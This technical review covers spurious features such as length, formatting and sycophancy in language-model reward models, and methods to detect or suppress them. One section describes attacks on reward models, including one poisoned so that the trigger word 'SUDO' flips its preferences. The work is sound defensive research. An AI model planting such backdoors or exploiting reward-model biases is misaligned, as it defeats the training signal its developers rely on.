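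A program with access to the true reward generated every reason in these experiments. Human annotators might sincerely write "more accurate" about an answer that impressed them by its length. ReCouPLe would then treat their preference as evidence about accuracy, and the bias toward length would remain. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be noisy or expensive to collect. They have not tested the method on language-model answers.

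### Predicting the prompt from the response

A prompt can also supply a training signal. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, reason that it should be possible to guess a prompt from a response that addresses it, and that padding and flattery should not help. Their method, CARP, measures how well the prompt can be guessed from the response and uses the result in training the reward model.

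Lu and colleagues collected 20,000 prompts with four responses each, three of them from large language models. A sparse autoencoder, which represents text with a small number of active features, processes each response. A linear decoder then learns to predict the prompt's embedding from those features. Because the four responses share a prompt but differ in style, the decoder should learn to rely on what they have in common. The squared prediction error, $e$, is low when a response fits its prompt. The reward model's loss for a preferred response $w$ and a rejected response $l$ becomes

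$$-\log\sigma\big(r_w-r_l+k\,(e_w-e_l)\big)$$

A model flexible enough to fit this loss perfectly would learn the ordinary score minus $k\,e$, so it would keep any bonus for length and add a bonus for staying on topic. Real training may behave differently because $k$ is very large. At the published value of 64,000 for the larger model, an error just 0.0001 higher for the preferred response shifts the margin by 6.4 points, and the pair contributes almost nothing to training. If the published values are all on the same scale, CARP mostly learns from pairs in which the preferred response also fits the prompt better, and this filtering could reduce length bias.

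With Gemma-2-9B, CARP raised the weighted average accuracy on RewardBench from 83.22% to 86.83%. Lu and colleagues adapted RRM to their training setup for comparison.

| RewardBench category | Standard | RRM | CARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 96.37% | 97.21% | 94.69% |
| Chat-Hard | 63.37% | 67.98% | 68.86% |
| Safety | 89.73% | 80.95% | 88.24% |
| Reasoning | 82.88% | 91.40% | 89.87% |
| Weighted average | 83.22% | 85.93% | 86.83% |

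With the smaller Gemma-2-2B, RRM scored 75.51% against CARP's 74.54%. CARP also scored below the standard model on safety at both sizes. A refusal to explain how to make a weapon contains few details of the request, so the decoder treats it as off-topic, while it treats a harmful answer as relevant. Lu and colleagues switch off the extra term when the preferred response has a much higher error than the rejected one, which affects about 7% of the training pairs.

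The decoder can distinguish a preferred response from a longer or more flattering rewrite of it 87.7% of the time, but its accuracy is only 48.7% at distinguishing preferred responses from rejected ones, about the same as guessing. Lu and colleagues see this as evidence that the signal does not simply repeat the preference labels. It also means that the signal carries almost no information about which response is better. As they acknowledge, a wrong answer can be entirely on topic, so the reward model must still learn correctness from the labels.

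CARP's theory assumes that spurious features are independent of the prompt. That is plausible for a fixed opening phrase, but some sycophancy depends heavily on the prompt. If a user states a mistaken belief, an answer that repeats and endorses it may make the prompt easier to reconstruct than one that corrects it. Restating the question could have the same effect.

### Rewrites that change more than one thing

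Most methods that use altered answers assume that a rewrite changes only what it was meant to change, but language models rarely manage this. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) shows how much such failures can matter with film reviews, some of which began with a vowel. The researchers added typos to the reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite each review to change its opening. GPT-4o also corrected the typos without being asked.

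Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite a review to begin with a consonant, and the review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the new version to begin with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6 because both rewrites were free of errors. The estimated effect of beginning with a vowel is therefore −2 points when the original is compared with the first rewrite, but zero when the two rewrites are compared.

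Their method, RATE, applies this double rewriting to a whole dataset. It compares each answer's first rewrite with the rewrite of that rewrite and averages the differences. This cancels out changes that the language model makes in both directions, such as correcting typos. When Reber and colleagues made typos more frequent, the estimates from single rewrites became increasingly wrong, while RATE's stayed near zero.

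On several leading public reward models, RATE estimated much smaller effects of length than a simple comparison of long and short answers did. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. Lu and colleagues' results suggest that at least one reward model does favour longer answers. They lengthened answers and then shortened the longer versions, using instructions modelled on RATE. Their standard reward model chose the shorter version only 24.6% of the time, compared with 48.0% for CARP. The longer versions may have contained more information, although the instructions were to preserve the content.

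RATE gives correct average effects under two assumptions. Unintended changes must follow the same distribution in both directions of rewriting, and their effect on the score must add to that of the intended change. Rewriting for length easily breaks the first assumption. Suppose lengthening an answer adds a useful example, and shortening it again removes the example. The two rewrites then differ in both length and content, but RATE attributes the whole difference in score to length. The second assumption fails, for example, if a reward model penalises typing errors more heavily in formal answers than in casual ones.

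Even when both assumptions hold, the errors cancel only on average, but a reward model trains on individual pairs. CROME is partly protected against the rewriting model's habits, because the rewritten answer is preferred when the rewrite improves the original and rejected when it degrades the original. If the two kinds of pair are equally common, the reward model gains nothing overall from a fixed bonus for the rewriting model's style.

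A developer could also make ties from the first and second rewrites, so that both answers share the same style. Some of these ties would still contain random differences in quality, which would lower the model's weight on quality, as the errors did for ties from separate writers. A consistent difference would do more damage. If the longer version usually contains an extra example that makes it better, labelling the pair a tie trains the model to offset the example's value, which it can do by learning to penalise length.

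## Finding and suppressing spurious features in a trained reward model

Retraining a reward model for each newly discovered bias is expensive, and many developers use public reward models that someone else trained. Several methods therefore avoid retraining. They find the activations that encode a spurious feature in a trained model, then change those activations, or the weights applied to them, before the model computes its score.

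### Holding neurons at a typical value

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* introduces CIRM, a method that edits the outputs of individual neurons. It covers five features: length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold type, and the share of the answer's words that also appear in the prompt.

CIRM runs 500 examples from RewardBench through the reward model and records every neuron's activation at the last token. For each feature, it ranks the neurons by the correlation between their activation and the amount of the feature. It selects the $k$ neurons at each end of the ranking, and an automatic search chooses $k$ for each feature. When the model scores new answers, CIRM replaces the activation of each selected neuron with its median over the 500 examples.

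The causal argument treats the selected neurons as mediators, which are quantities through which one thing affects another. A text $x$ affects the score $r$ through the selected neurons $m(x)$ and also through the rest of the network. An ordinary reward model compares $r(x_1,m(x_1))$ with $r(x_2,m(x_2))$. CIRM instead computes

$$r(x_1,m^*)-r(x_2,m^*)$$

where $m^*$ holds the medians. In causal terms this is a controlled direct effect, the effect of the text with the mediators held fixed. If the selected neurons carried all the information about length and no other information, the result would be the difference in score between two answers of equal length.

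The table shows accuracy on RewardBench pairs in which the preferred answer has less of the feature, so a model that rewards the feature will tend to get them wrong. GRM has 2 billion parameters and FsfairX is larger. The numbers of pairs are inferred here from the published percentages.

| Feature | Pairs | GRM, before and after | FsfairX, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1,210 | 89.34%, 89.42% | 77.93%, 78.02% |
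| Overlap with prompt | 257 | 89.88%, 90.27% | 82.49%, 83.27% |
| Exclamation marks | 97 | 85.57%, 85.57% | 71.13%, 72.16% |
| Paragraphs | 279 | 90.68%, 89.61% | 75.63%, 74.91% |
| Bold type | 3 | 100%, 100% | 66.67%, 66.67% |

If those numbers are right, each gain in the table amounts to at most two more pairs ranked correctly, and the gain on length is one pair for each model. The edit raised overall accuracy by less than 0.2 points. A plain length penalty raised FsfairX's accuracy on the length pairs to 85.12% and its overall accuracy by 3 points, but lowered its accuracy from 95.14% to 93.45% on pairs where the preferred answer was longer.

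CIRM had a clearer effect on GRM when the models picked the best and worst of five answers to new prompts. The best answer had more exclamation marks than the worst in 67.6% of cases before the edit and 61.9% after, and it was longer in 54.9% before and 51.7% after. With FsfairX, both percentages rose slightly. The search had selected 21,500 neurons in GRM but only 1,900 in FsfairX, which may explain the difference.

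The way CIRM selects neurons may also limit its effect. A neuron can correlate with length without influencing the score. Most of the selected neurons are in early layers and may only encode surface features of the text. Other neurons can still pass the same information to the reward head.

### Sparse autoencoders

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated features, so suppressing it affects all of them. A sparse autoencoder, the tool that CARP applies to responses, tries to separate them. It takes a hidden state $h$, the vector that a layer computes for one token, and rewrites it as a longer vector $z$ in which most entries are zero:

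$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat h=W_d z+b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat h$ close to $h$ and penalises the total size of $z$, so the autoencoder learns to describe each hidden state with a few active entries, called features. People can often interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used this technique against formatting bias. They had a language model write 500 answers in Markdown, each with a plain-text copy, and looked for the autoencoder features whose activation rose most consistently with the Markdown. Setting the top ten to zero raised accuracy on the hardest level of RM-Bench by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models. As with CIRM, the strongest candidate features were mostly in early layers. Some of the change may come from replacing each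 hidden state with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which the method also does. In the edited layers, reconstruction alone shifted scores by 0.65 to 1.14 points, depending on the layer.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tests sparse autoencoders against deliberate attacks. The researchers took pairs of answers that a reward model ranked correctly and altered them until the ranking reversed. In one attack, GPT-4o replaced influential words with near-synonyms. In another, the researchers added a warning to the better answer and gave the worse one an assurance that it was "helpful and safe". A third attack used a reward model poisoned during training so that the word "SUDO" in the prompt reversed its preferences.

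The researchers then trained a small classifier to distinguish altered pairs from untouched ones. On Anthropic's harmlessness data, it detected paraphrased pairs with 92 to 95% accuracy from autoencoder features and 51 to 56% from ordinary hidden states. For pairs with added phrases, accuracy was 94 to 98% and 69 to 79%, respectively. The gap may partly arise because the researchers averaged the ordinary hidden states over all tokens, which can blur a brief signal, but encoded each token before averaging the autoencoder features. The classifier may also have learned to recognise GPT-4o's wording instead of the reversed preference, since only the altered pairs contained that wording.

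Correcting the rankings was harder than detecting the attacks. The study compares three corrections. The first suppresses a direction in the ordinary hidden states, and the second suppresses the autoencoder features that the attack raised most. The third adds a learned weighted sum of all the autoencoder features to the score. The table shows results on the harmlessness data for a reward model built on Qwen3-4B.

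| Attack and correction | Untouched pairs ranked correctly | Altered pairs ranked correctly | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 100% | 0% | 83.0% |
| *Paraphrase* | | | |
| Suppress hidden-state direction | 79.8% | 28.6% | 82.9% |
| Suppress autoencoder features | 76.8% | 44.0% | 59.6% |
| Learned correction | 93.5% | 33.3% | 83.0% |
| *Added phrases* | | | |
| Suppress hidden-state direction | 47.6% | 40.8% | 16.9% |
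| Suppress autoencoder features | 74.8% | 60.5% | 57.9% |
| Learned correction | 93.9% | 95.2% | 82.6% |

The first row is 100% and 0% because of how the researchers chose the pairs. Random guessing would score about 50% in both columns, so all three corrections for paraphrases leave the model worse than chance on altered pairs. Suppressing autoencoder features also lowers accuracy on RewardBench 2 by more than 23 points, although the drop was only about 6 points in a model built on Llama-3.1-8B.

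Suppression worked best against the poisoned model, where it corrected 95.1% of altered pairs and kept 95.6% of untouched pairs correct. A single fixed word probably activates a few features strongly, whereas a paraphrase spreads small changes over many. The learned correction is trained on altered pairs labeled with the correct preference and removes no features, so it is closer to training an additional reward head than to suppression.

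### Averaging over a feature's possible values

Song, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Reward Adjustment*, apply sparse autoencoders to process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution. They compare incorrect steps that received high scores with all other steps and select the features whose average activation differs most reliably between the two groups. For each new step, they set the selected features to a range of values $z$, score the step each time, and average the results:

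$$\hat R(x)=\sum_z r(x,z)\,P(z)$$

$P(z)$ is how often the value occurs in the data. Song and colleagues call this a backdoor adjustment, a standard way of removing a confounder's influence by averaging over its values. In practice it is close to CIRM. If the score were linear in the feature, averaging over all values would give the same score as fixing the feature at its mean. The calculation describes how the reward model reacts to edits to its internal state, not how annotators would have judged a different text.

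The adjusted scores guided a search that kept the four best partial solutions at each step. Averaged over three language models and two reward models, the share of correct answers rose from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K. Editing the selected features lowered the scores of incorrect, high-scoring steps by about 0.04 and had little effect on other steps. Editing randomly chosen features barely changed the scores.

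The selected features therefore affect the score, but they may not be spurious. A feature that marks a difficult topic would also be more common among incorrect steps. The selection rule requires a t-statistic above 4, which in a large sample can reflect a tiny difference. With 50,000 steps in each group, a difference of about 0.025 standard deviations would be enough.

### Having a language model propose the bias

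CIRM and SteerRM need someone to name the bias first, whereas *RewardExplainer* trains a language model, the explainer, to suggest what a reward model is rewarding. Given two answers and which one scored higher, the explainer describes behaviours that might account for the difference, such as restating the user's situation. Another language model tests each suggestion by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. The suggestion passes if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it. The explainer is then trained to prefer its suggestions that passed over those that failed.

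Testing both directions gives some protection against the rewriting errors that RATE exposed. If the rewriting model improves every text it rewrites, additions will seem to work but removals will fail. For FsfairX, 48.4% of the best explainer's suggestions passed both tests, compared with 35.6% of GPT-4o's. About 25% would pass by chance if each edit were equally likely to raise or lower the score.

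The study identified six possible biases from 50 pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B. Besides the three mentioned earlier, they are restating the user's context, broadening the scope beyond the question, and using more decisive wording. The edits can show that a behaviour raises the score, but not that it is spurious. A language model made that judgement by filtering out behaviours that seemed relevant to quality. Whether a behaviour is spurious can depend on the case. In the study's example, a user says that a system's accuracy will be around 70% and varies by about 2 points between runs. An answer that adds "80–90% confidence" invents a number, but one that gives a range of 68 to 72% would be more useful than 70% alone.

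The researchers also used the six biases to retrain reward models. They rewrote rejected answers to include a bias and trained the models to keep preferring the chosen answer. FsfairX's accuracy on RewardHackBench, which pairs good answers with flawed ones that look convincing, rose from 70.2% to 77.8%. Training on the same amount of general preference data raised it to 74.8%, so more than half of the gain could have come from extra training alone.

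### Whether a feature can be cut out cleanly

A clean edit removes the spurious feature and leaves everything else unchanged. How clean an edit is depends on the data used to find the feature. In the earlier worked example (this reference's own calculation), length has a correlation of 0.6 with true quality and 0.49 with the model's imperfect measure of quality. A method that ranks neurons by their correlation with length could therefore select a neuron that measures quality.

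The same problem arises with directions. Suppose a researcher takes the average difference between the longer and the shorter answer in each pair and removes that direction from the reward head's weights. Longer answers are also better on average, so the direction contains 0.6 units of quality for every unit of length. Comparing versions of the same answer that differ only in length gives a direction for length alone.

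| Direction removed | Weight on length relative to quality | Accuracy as in training | Accuracy after the correlation reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 82.2% | 73.3% |
| Longer answers minus shorter ones | −0.60 | 70.5% | 82.1% |
| Same answer at two lengths | 0 | 80.4% | 80.4% |

Removing the first direction makes the model penalise length, and a penalty on correlation can have the same effect. This is a reason to prefer SteerRM's matched pairs to CIRM's correlations, at least for formatting, because a program can create the pairs by removing formatting without changing the words.

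*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) makes the same point about probing classifiers, small models that predict a concept from an embedding. It proves that such a classifier is likely to use features that merely correlate with the concept, even when the concept's own features would predict it perfectly. Removing the features it uses can therefore leave part of the concept in place and damage features that the task needs.

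Suppressing a feature can remove useful information even when it leaves all other features intact. If a user asks for a bulleted list, a reward model that can no longer detect bullets can't distinguish answers that followed the instruction from those that didn't.

### Whether the fault lies in the reward head

The embedding may already contain a good measure of quality, in which case only the reward head needs to change. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) similarly found that image classifiers trained on images whose backgrounds correlated with the objects had learned features of both. The proposed remedy, deep feature reweighting, retrains only the network's last layer on a small dataset in which every combination of object and background is equally common.

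In the worked example, this would fix the problem completely. Length and quality are uncorrelated in the new data, so the best weight on length is zero and a later change in the correlation does no harm. But retraining the last layer can't recover information that the embedding lacks. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) note that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer, and they got better results by retraining on features from all layers. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested last-layer retraining on medical data and found that the retrained models could still rely on spurious features.

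*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains a sparse autoencoder on the last layer of a reward model. Because the reward head is linear, the score becomes a sum with one term per feature, which shows what the model rewards. The method then flags features that contribute unusually large amounts to the scores of known bad answers. However, it is applied to a reward model reconstructed from a trained policy's behaviour, not to the original one.

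Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, come closer to testing whether changing the head is enough. They built RewardHackBench, whose 1,203 pairs include legal and policy questions on which lawyers wrote or revised the good answers and a language model wrote flawed versions of similar length. For each reward model, they chose the three or four kinds of flaw on which it did worst, such as invented authority or missing caveats. They took the training pairs that the model ranked wrongly and averaged the difference in embedding between the flawed and the good answer, which gave one direction $v_k$ per kind of flaw. They then edited the head's weights $w$ and left the backbone alone:

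$$w_{\text{new}}=w-\alpha P w$$

$P$ projects onto the span of the directions, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The table averages the published results for eight reward models. The fine-tuned models were trained on the same pairs mixed with five times as many general pairs.

| Reward model | Chosen kinds of flaw | Other kinds of flaw | RM-Bench, hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.3% | 79.9% | 56.4% |
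| Fine-tuned | 69.6% | 82.1% | 57.0% |
| HARVE | 86.2% | 80.9% | 61.7% |

Liu and colleagues report smaller average gains than these in their summary, 21.1 points on the chosen flaws and 2.4 on RM-Bench. Almost half of the average gain on RM-Bench comes from one model, which improved by 20.7 points, and the researchers took RM-Bench into account when choosing $\alpha$. The gain on the chosen flaws is still good evidence that the embeddings contained information the original heads were using badly.

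That information is only partly spurious. The flawed answers really are worse, so $v_k$ reflects their missing caveats or broken reasoning as well as whatever made them attractive. The values of $\alpha$ also suggest that HARVE does more than remove a feature, and in effect adjusts the head to favour the better answers. On the training pairs that define $v_k$, the edit multiplies the flawed answers' average lead in score by $1-\alpha$. At $\alpha=1$ the lead disappears, and above 1 the good answers score higher on average. Liu and colleagues chose values between 1.1 and 2.5 for all eight models, so every edited head penalises the directions it used to reward.

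Liu and colleagues estimated a style direction by comparing long and short answers. Removing it lowered accuracy on the chosen flaws by 0.8 points on average. Removing only the part of each $v_k$ unrelated to style raised accuracy by 5.3 points, while removing the whole of $v_k$ raised it by 16.7. A simple explanation is that a ranking changes only when the gap between two scores changes sign, so two small edits can each narrow many gaps without reversing them, but reverse them when combined. Liu and colleagues instead conclude that the directions interact, but the score is a weighted sum and contains no interactions.

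HARVE also did not improve average accuracy on the benchmark's general pairs in which polished writing hides a flaw, which went from 79.8% to 78.7%. HARVE did not use these pairs to find its directions, so they may need directions of their own, or the embedding may not encode the flaws clearly enough for any head to use. Refitting the whole head on style-balanced pairs, with the backbone frozen, would help distinguish these explanations.

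## How well separation holds when the data change

A reward model that ignores length should keep its accuracy when length no longer correlates with quality. Researchers check this with "out of distribution" tests, but they use that term for two different experiments. In some papers, they weaken or reverse a known correlation from the training data in the test data. In others, they test on a dataset from another source, which may differ from the training data in many ways that nobody has measured.

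### A known change and an unknown one

The agreement-phrase test of Ng and colleagues varies a known association, how often the phrase appears with the correct answer. If accuracy holds as the association weakens, the score can't depend much on the phrase. The model may still reward length or formatting, which the test doesn't vary.

Results on a new dataset are harder to interpret. The five outside mathematics sets that Yang and colleagues used contain new problems, but CodeLlama-7B wrote the solutions in all the test sets, and a correct solution is always preferred to an incorrect one. The design doesn't control whether length correlates with correctness more or less strongly than in training. A method could even do better on these sets by relying on a spurious feature that still predicts the preferred solution in the new data.

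The dialogue sets also differ in what their labels mean. Anthropic's labels record which answer people found more helpful or harmless, while each TruthfulQA pair contains a verified correct answer and an incorrect one. A reward model can therefore lose accuracy on TruthfulQA because it learned a somewhat different standard, even if it learned nothing spurious.

### When length stops helping

The worked example shows how large a known change must be before separation helps. In the table, the weights stay as learned in training, when length had a correlation of 0.6 with quality, and only the correlation in the new data changes. The calculations in this part are this reference's own.

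| Correlation of length with quality in the new data | Accuracy with quality and length | Accuracy with quality alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, as in training | 82.2% | 80.4% |
| 0.5 | 81.4% | 80.4% |
| 0.4 | 80.6% | 80.4% |
| 0.37 | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| 0.3 | 79.9% | 80.4% |
| 0 | 77.6% | 80.4% |
| −0.6 | 73.3% | 80.4% |

The score that uses length performs better until the correlation between length and quality falls to about 0.37. A successful separation would therefore look like a mistake on a new dataset where length is a somewhat weaker sign of quality, because ignoring length helps only when the correlation falls further.

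The table also assumes that the model measures quality as accurately in the new data as in the old. This may not hold when a reward model trained on everyday questions scores legal advice. Suppose the variance of its error rises from 0.5 to 1.5. A score based on quality alone then picks the better answer in only 71.8% of pairs, and adding length helps as long as the correlation is above about 0.15. At a correlation of 0.3, the score with length is 1.1 points ahead, whereas in the table it is half a point behind.

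Separation generally helps when the relation between the spurious feature and quality changes enough while the relation between the causal features and quality stays the same. An experiment that reverses a planted correlation and leaves the content unchanged meets both conditions by design, but a new dataset may meet neither.

### What the reward-model experiments report

The next table sorts published results by the kind of test. "Standard" is the comparison model without the method, and the gain is in percentage points. RM-Bench has its own group because it tests whether a model can judge substance regardless of style. The correct answer has the more elaborate style at the easiest level, and the incorrect answer does at the hardest.

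| Method and test | Model | Standard | With method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Known correlation weakened or reversed* | | | | |
| CARD, agreement phrase | BERT | 47% | 63% | 16 |
| CARD, concepts in reviews | BERT | 31% | 60% | 29 |
| ReCouPLe, cube colours swapped | Small robot network | 70.5% | 98.5% | 28 |
| High-contrast ties, hotel details | 1 billion parameters | 64% | 87% | 23 |
| CausalRM, planted phrase | 7 billion | 59.2% | 70.6% | 11.4 |
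| *Style favours the incorrect answer (RM-Bench, hardest level)* | | | | |
| DynaCF | 4 billion | 41.3% | 50.0% | 8.7 |
| DynaCF | 8 billion | 49.8% | 54.4% | 4.6 |
| HARVE, average of eight models | Various | 56.4% | 61.7% | 5.3 |
| *New dataset or task* | | | | |
| ReCouPLe, new robot task | Small robot network | 54.7% | 66.3% | 11.6 |
| CausalRM, other mathematics sets | 7 billion | 83.0% | 85.6% | 2.6 |
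| CausalRM, other dialogue sets | 7 billion | 59.7% | 62.3% | 2.6 |
| CROME, RewardBench | 9 billion | 79.1% | 85.5% | 6.3 |
| CARP, RewardBench | 9 billion | 83.2% | 86.8% | 3.6 |
| DynaCF, RewardBench | 4 billion | 83.2% | 85.5% | 2.3 |
| DynaCF, RewardBench | 8 billion | 86.9% | 87.5% | 0.6 |
| DynaCF, RewardBench 2 | 4 billion | 63.5% | 66.1% | 2.6 |
| DynaCF, RewardBench 2 | 8 billion | 67.9% | 68.0% | 0.1 |

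The hotel model is a policy trained directly on preferences. The ReCouPLe rows show results for the strict variant, and the colour-swap row is an average over four tasks with camera images.

The gains are much larger when researchers reverse a known correlation. Those experiments also use smaller models, and their correlations are stronger than those in most preference data, so the rows are not directly comparable. But DynaCF shows the same pattern within a single trained model. The 8-billion-parameter version gains 4.6 points where style favours the incorrect answer and less than one point on either general benchmark.

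In a second comparison of this kind, CausalRM scores 2.6 points higher than the standard model on the four outside dialogue sets after training on ordinary data. When the training data contain the planted phrase, and the phrase is also added to some test answers, its lead on the same sets is 7.3 points (61.2% against 53.9%). The method helps more when training contains a strong misleading cue, which is consistent with the break-even calculation. But the cue's harm varies widely between datasets. It lowered the standard model's score by 12.0 points on MT-Bench and by 0.2 on TruthfulQA.

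Most of CausalRM's advantage on ordinary data looks like a general improvement in accuracy, which isn't evidence that it separates causal from non-causal factors. If the advantage came mainly from ignoring correlations that break down elsewhere, the lead should be clearly larger on outside data than on data from the training source. In mathematics, the lead is 2.6 points on outside data and 2.2 on data from the training source. In dialogue, it is 2.6 and 1.7. The differences of 0.4 and 0.9 points are about as large as the variation between runs.

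ReCouPLe's result on a new robot task should be read similarly. The task was to pick up an object and place it, and training had included the same task with a wall in the way. The strict variant led by 11.6 points on the new task, but it had already led by 7.3 points on the training version, so much of its lead may come from having learned that version better. On another training task, pushing an object past a wall, it scored 5 points lower than the comparison model.

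The effect of model size is uncertain. DynaCF's gains are smaller for the 8-billion-parameter model than for the 4-billion-parameter model on all three benchmarks, and Liu and colleagues suggest that smaller reward models are more vulnerable to shortcuts. However, they also trained the larger model with twice the maximum sequence length, so size is not the only difference. On RewardBench 2, the larger model's safety score rose by 2.9 points but its overall score rose by only 0.1, so its scores in the other categories must have fallen on average.

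### Causal predictors outside reward modelling

Other fields have tested the underlying idea for longer, mostly on data with naturally occurring changes. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt compared models trained on causal features with models trained on all available features, using 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset contains several domains, such as different groups of people, so a model can be trained on some domains and tested on another.

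Nastl and Hardt sorted the features by hand, with help from published research and a medical practitioner. For predicting diabetes, they classed education and former smoking as causal. They classed obesity as "arguably causal" because it raises the risk of diabetes, but insulin treatment can also cause weight gain. They classed high blood pressure as anti-causal because diabetes contributes to it. They then trained a wide range of models on each group of features, tried 50 settings for each method, and chose among them by accuracy on validation data from the training domains.

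In all 16 tasks, models using all features were more accurate than models using only causal features, both in the training domains and in the new one. Within the margin of error, they also lost no more accuracy in the new domain than the models using only causal features did. Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain. Special-purpose methods such as invariant risk minimisation did about as well as ordinary models restricted to causal or arguably causal features.

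These results don't refute the theory behind causal prediction, which makes a claim about the worst case:

$$\theta_{\text{causal}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\sup_{Q}\;\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(Y,f_\theta(X))\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the prediction error and $Q$ ranges over every distribution that interventions on the features could produce, however extreme. The causal weights have the smallest error under the worst such $Q$. Another model can do better under a mild change, just as the score with length does at a correlation of 0.5. The guarantee also requires that the data include every direct cause of the outcome and that the process that turns causes into outcomes stay the same. Nastl and Hardt argue that ordinary tabular data are unlikely to meet these assumptions. In their simulations, too, causal features performed better only after a strong shift.

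Preference data differ from these tasks because annotators read an answer before judging it, so a reward model has no counterpart to high blood pressure, an effect of the outcome that helps to predict it. This difference can't explain the whole result, because Nastl and Hardt identified no anti-causal features in 11 of their 16 tasks, and models using all features still did better there. The other features probably stood in for causes that the causal group left out, much as length stands in for unmeasured quality in the worked example. In the hospital mortality task, the causal group had only 5 of 7,491 features.

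Nastl and Hardt cite a similar result from 2020, when a large comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz on image datasets found that no method designed for new domains systematically beat ordinary training. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give two reasons why invariance methods often lose on realistic benchmarks. The training data are usually not enough to identify which features have a stable relation to the outcome. Even when they are, the stable features may predict the outcome poorly in the target domain.

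### Hidden causes and the choice of features

A recent explanation starts from causes that nobody recorded. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, in *When Shifts Happen*, consider a hidden factor that influences both the features and the outcome and that becomes more or less common from one environment to another. Their analysis rests on an identity for mutual information, one version of which is

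$$I(\phi;Y)=I(\phi;Y\mid E)+I(\phi;E)-I(\phi;E\mid Y)$$

where $\phi$ is the model's representation, $Y$ the outcome and $E$ the environment. The first term on the right is what the representation reveals about the outcome within an environment. The other two measure how much the representation differs between environments, before and after taking the outcome into account. An invariance method can bring those two terms to zero by discarding features, but it may lower the first term as well. Conversely, a feature that is neither a cause nor an effect of the outcome can carry information about the hidden factor. Adding it raises the first term and makes the relation between features and outcome more stable across environments.

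In preference data, a writer's care could make answers both better and longer. Suppose one dataset comes from more careful writers than another, but care has the same effects in both. Length is then a useful sign of care in each dataset, and a reward model that ignores it loses accuracy on both. If the second dataset instead comes from writers who pad their answers, length no longer indicates care there.

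Reddy and colleagues also measured accuracy in new domains using Nastl and Hardt's three nested groups of features.

| Training method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Ordinary neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO (trains for the worst group) | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
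| V-REx (evens out errors across environments) | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

The strictest selection does worst with every method, which confirms the main finding of Nastl and Hardt. But three of the five methods do slightly better with the arguably causal features than with all features. For the ordinary neural network, leaving out the least plausible features lowers accuracy in the training domains from 83.6% to 81.9% and raises it in new domains by about half a point. This is a small version of the trade-off in the worked example, although gaps of this size could be due to chance. For a reward model, these results suggest removing features that clearly should not count and keeping the doubtful ones.

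A causally constrained model can predict better than an unconstrained one when the shift is strong enough. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) gives a hypothetical example in which models learn to predict lung cancer risk from an observational study and are then applied to a clinical trial, where the correlations between the features are different. The constrained model has higher error than the unconstrained one on data like the training data, but lower error in the trial.

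Averages can also hide a causal method's intended benefit. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports an invariance method whose accuracy was only competitive on average across domains but was the highest in the worst domain. The paper calls for more real datasets that exhibit worst-case behaviour. Nastl and Hardt view this shortage differently, placing the burden of proof on proponents of causal methods to supply real benchmarks on which those methods succeed.

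In the TCRI experiments, choosing among trained models by a measure of conditional independence worked better than choosing by validation accuracy. ReCouPLe shows that accuracy on familiar data can reveal little about accuracy when the data change. When Hwang and colleagues removed the loss that keeps the rest of the reward equal, average accuracy on familiar robot data fell only from 99.5% to 98.0%. After the colours were swapped, accuracy was 72.6% without this loss and 87.2% with the full method.

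### Checking with labelled pairs from the new data

A developer who can label some pairs from the new setting can use them to choose which score to use there. Kostin and colleagues study this situation for linear regression. The learner has many labelled examples from the source and a few from the target. Causal knowledge supplies a list of candidate feature sets, each of which may have a stable relation to the outcome. The learner trains one predictor per set on the source data, then uses the target examples to choose or combine the predictors.

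Whether this beats ignoring the causal knowledge depends on the margin $\Delta$, the difference in target error between the best candidate and the others. With $M$ candidates and $n$ labelled target examples, the knowledge helps if $\Delta$ exceeds roughly $(\log M)/n$, provided the source sample is large and the inputs don't shift too far. Below that margin, no procedure can reliably match the error of the best candidate. Kostin and colleagues also show that large structural shifts produce large margins, so causal knowledge is easiest to exploit when the data have changed a lot. A simple comparison on validation data may need a much larger margin, of order $1/\sqrt n$, which they avoid by combining predictors more carefully.

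These bounds concern squared error, but pairwise accuracy in the worked example follows the same pattern (again, this reference's calculation). The table shows how many labelled pairs a developer would need for an 80% chance of detecting, at the 5% significance level, that quality alone is the better score.

| Correlation in the new data | Lead of quality alone | Labelled pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
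| 0.3 | 0.6 points | about 27,000 |
| 0 | 2.8 points | about 1,200 |
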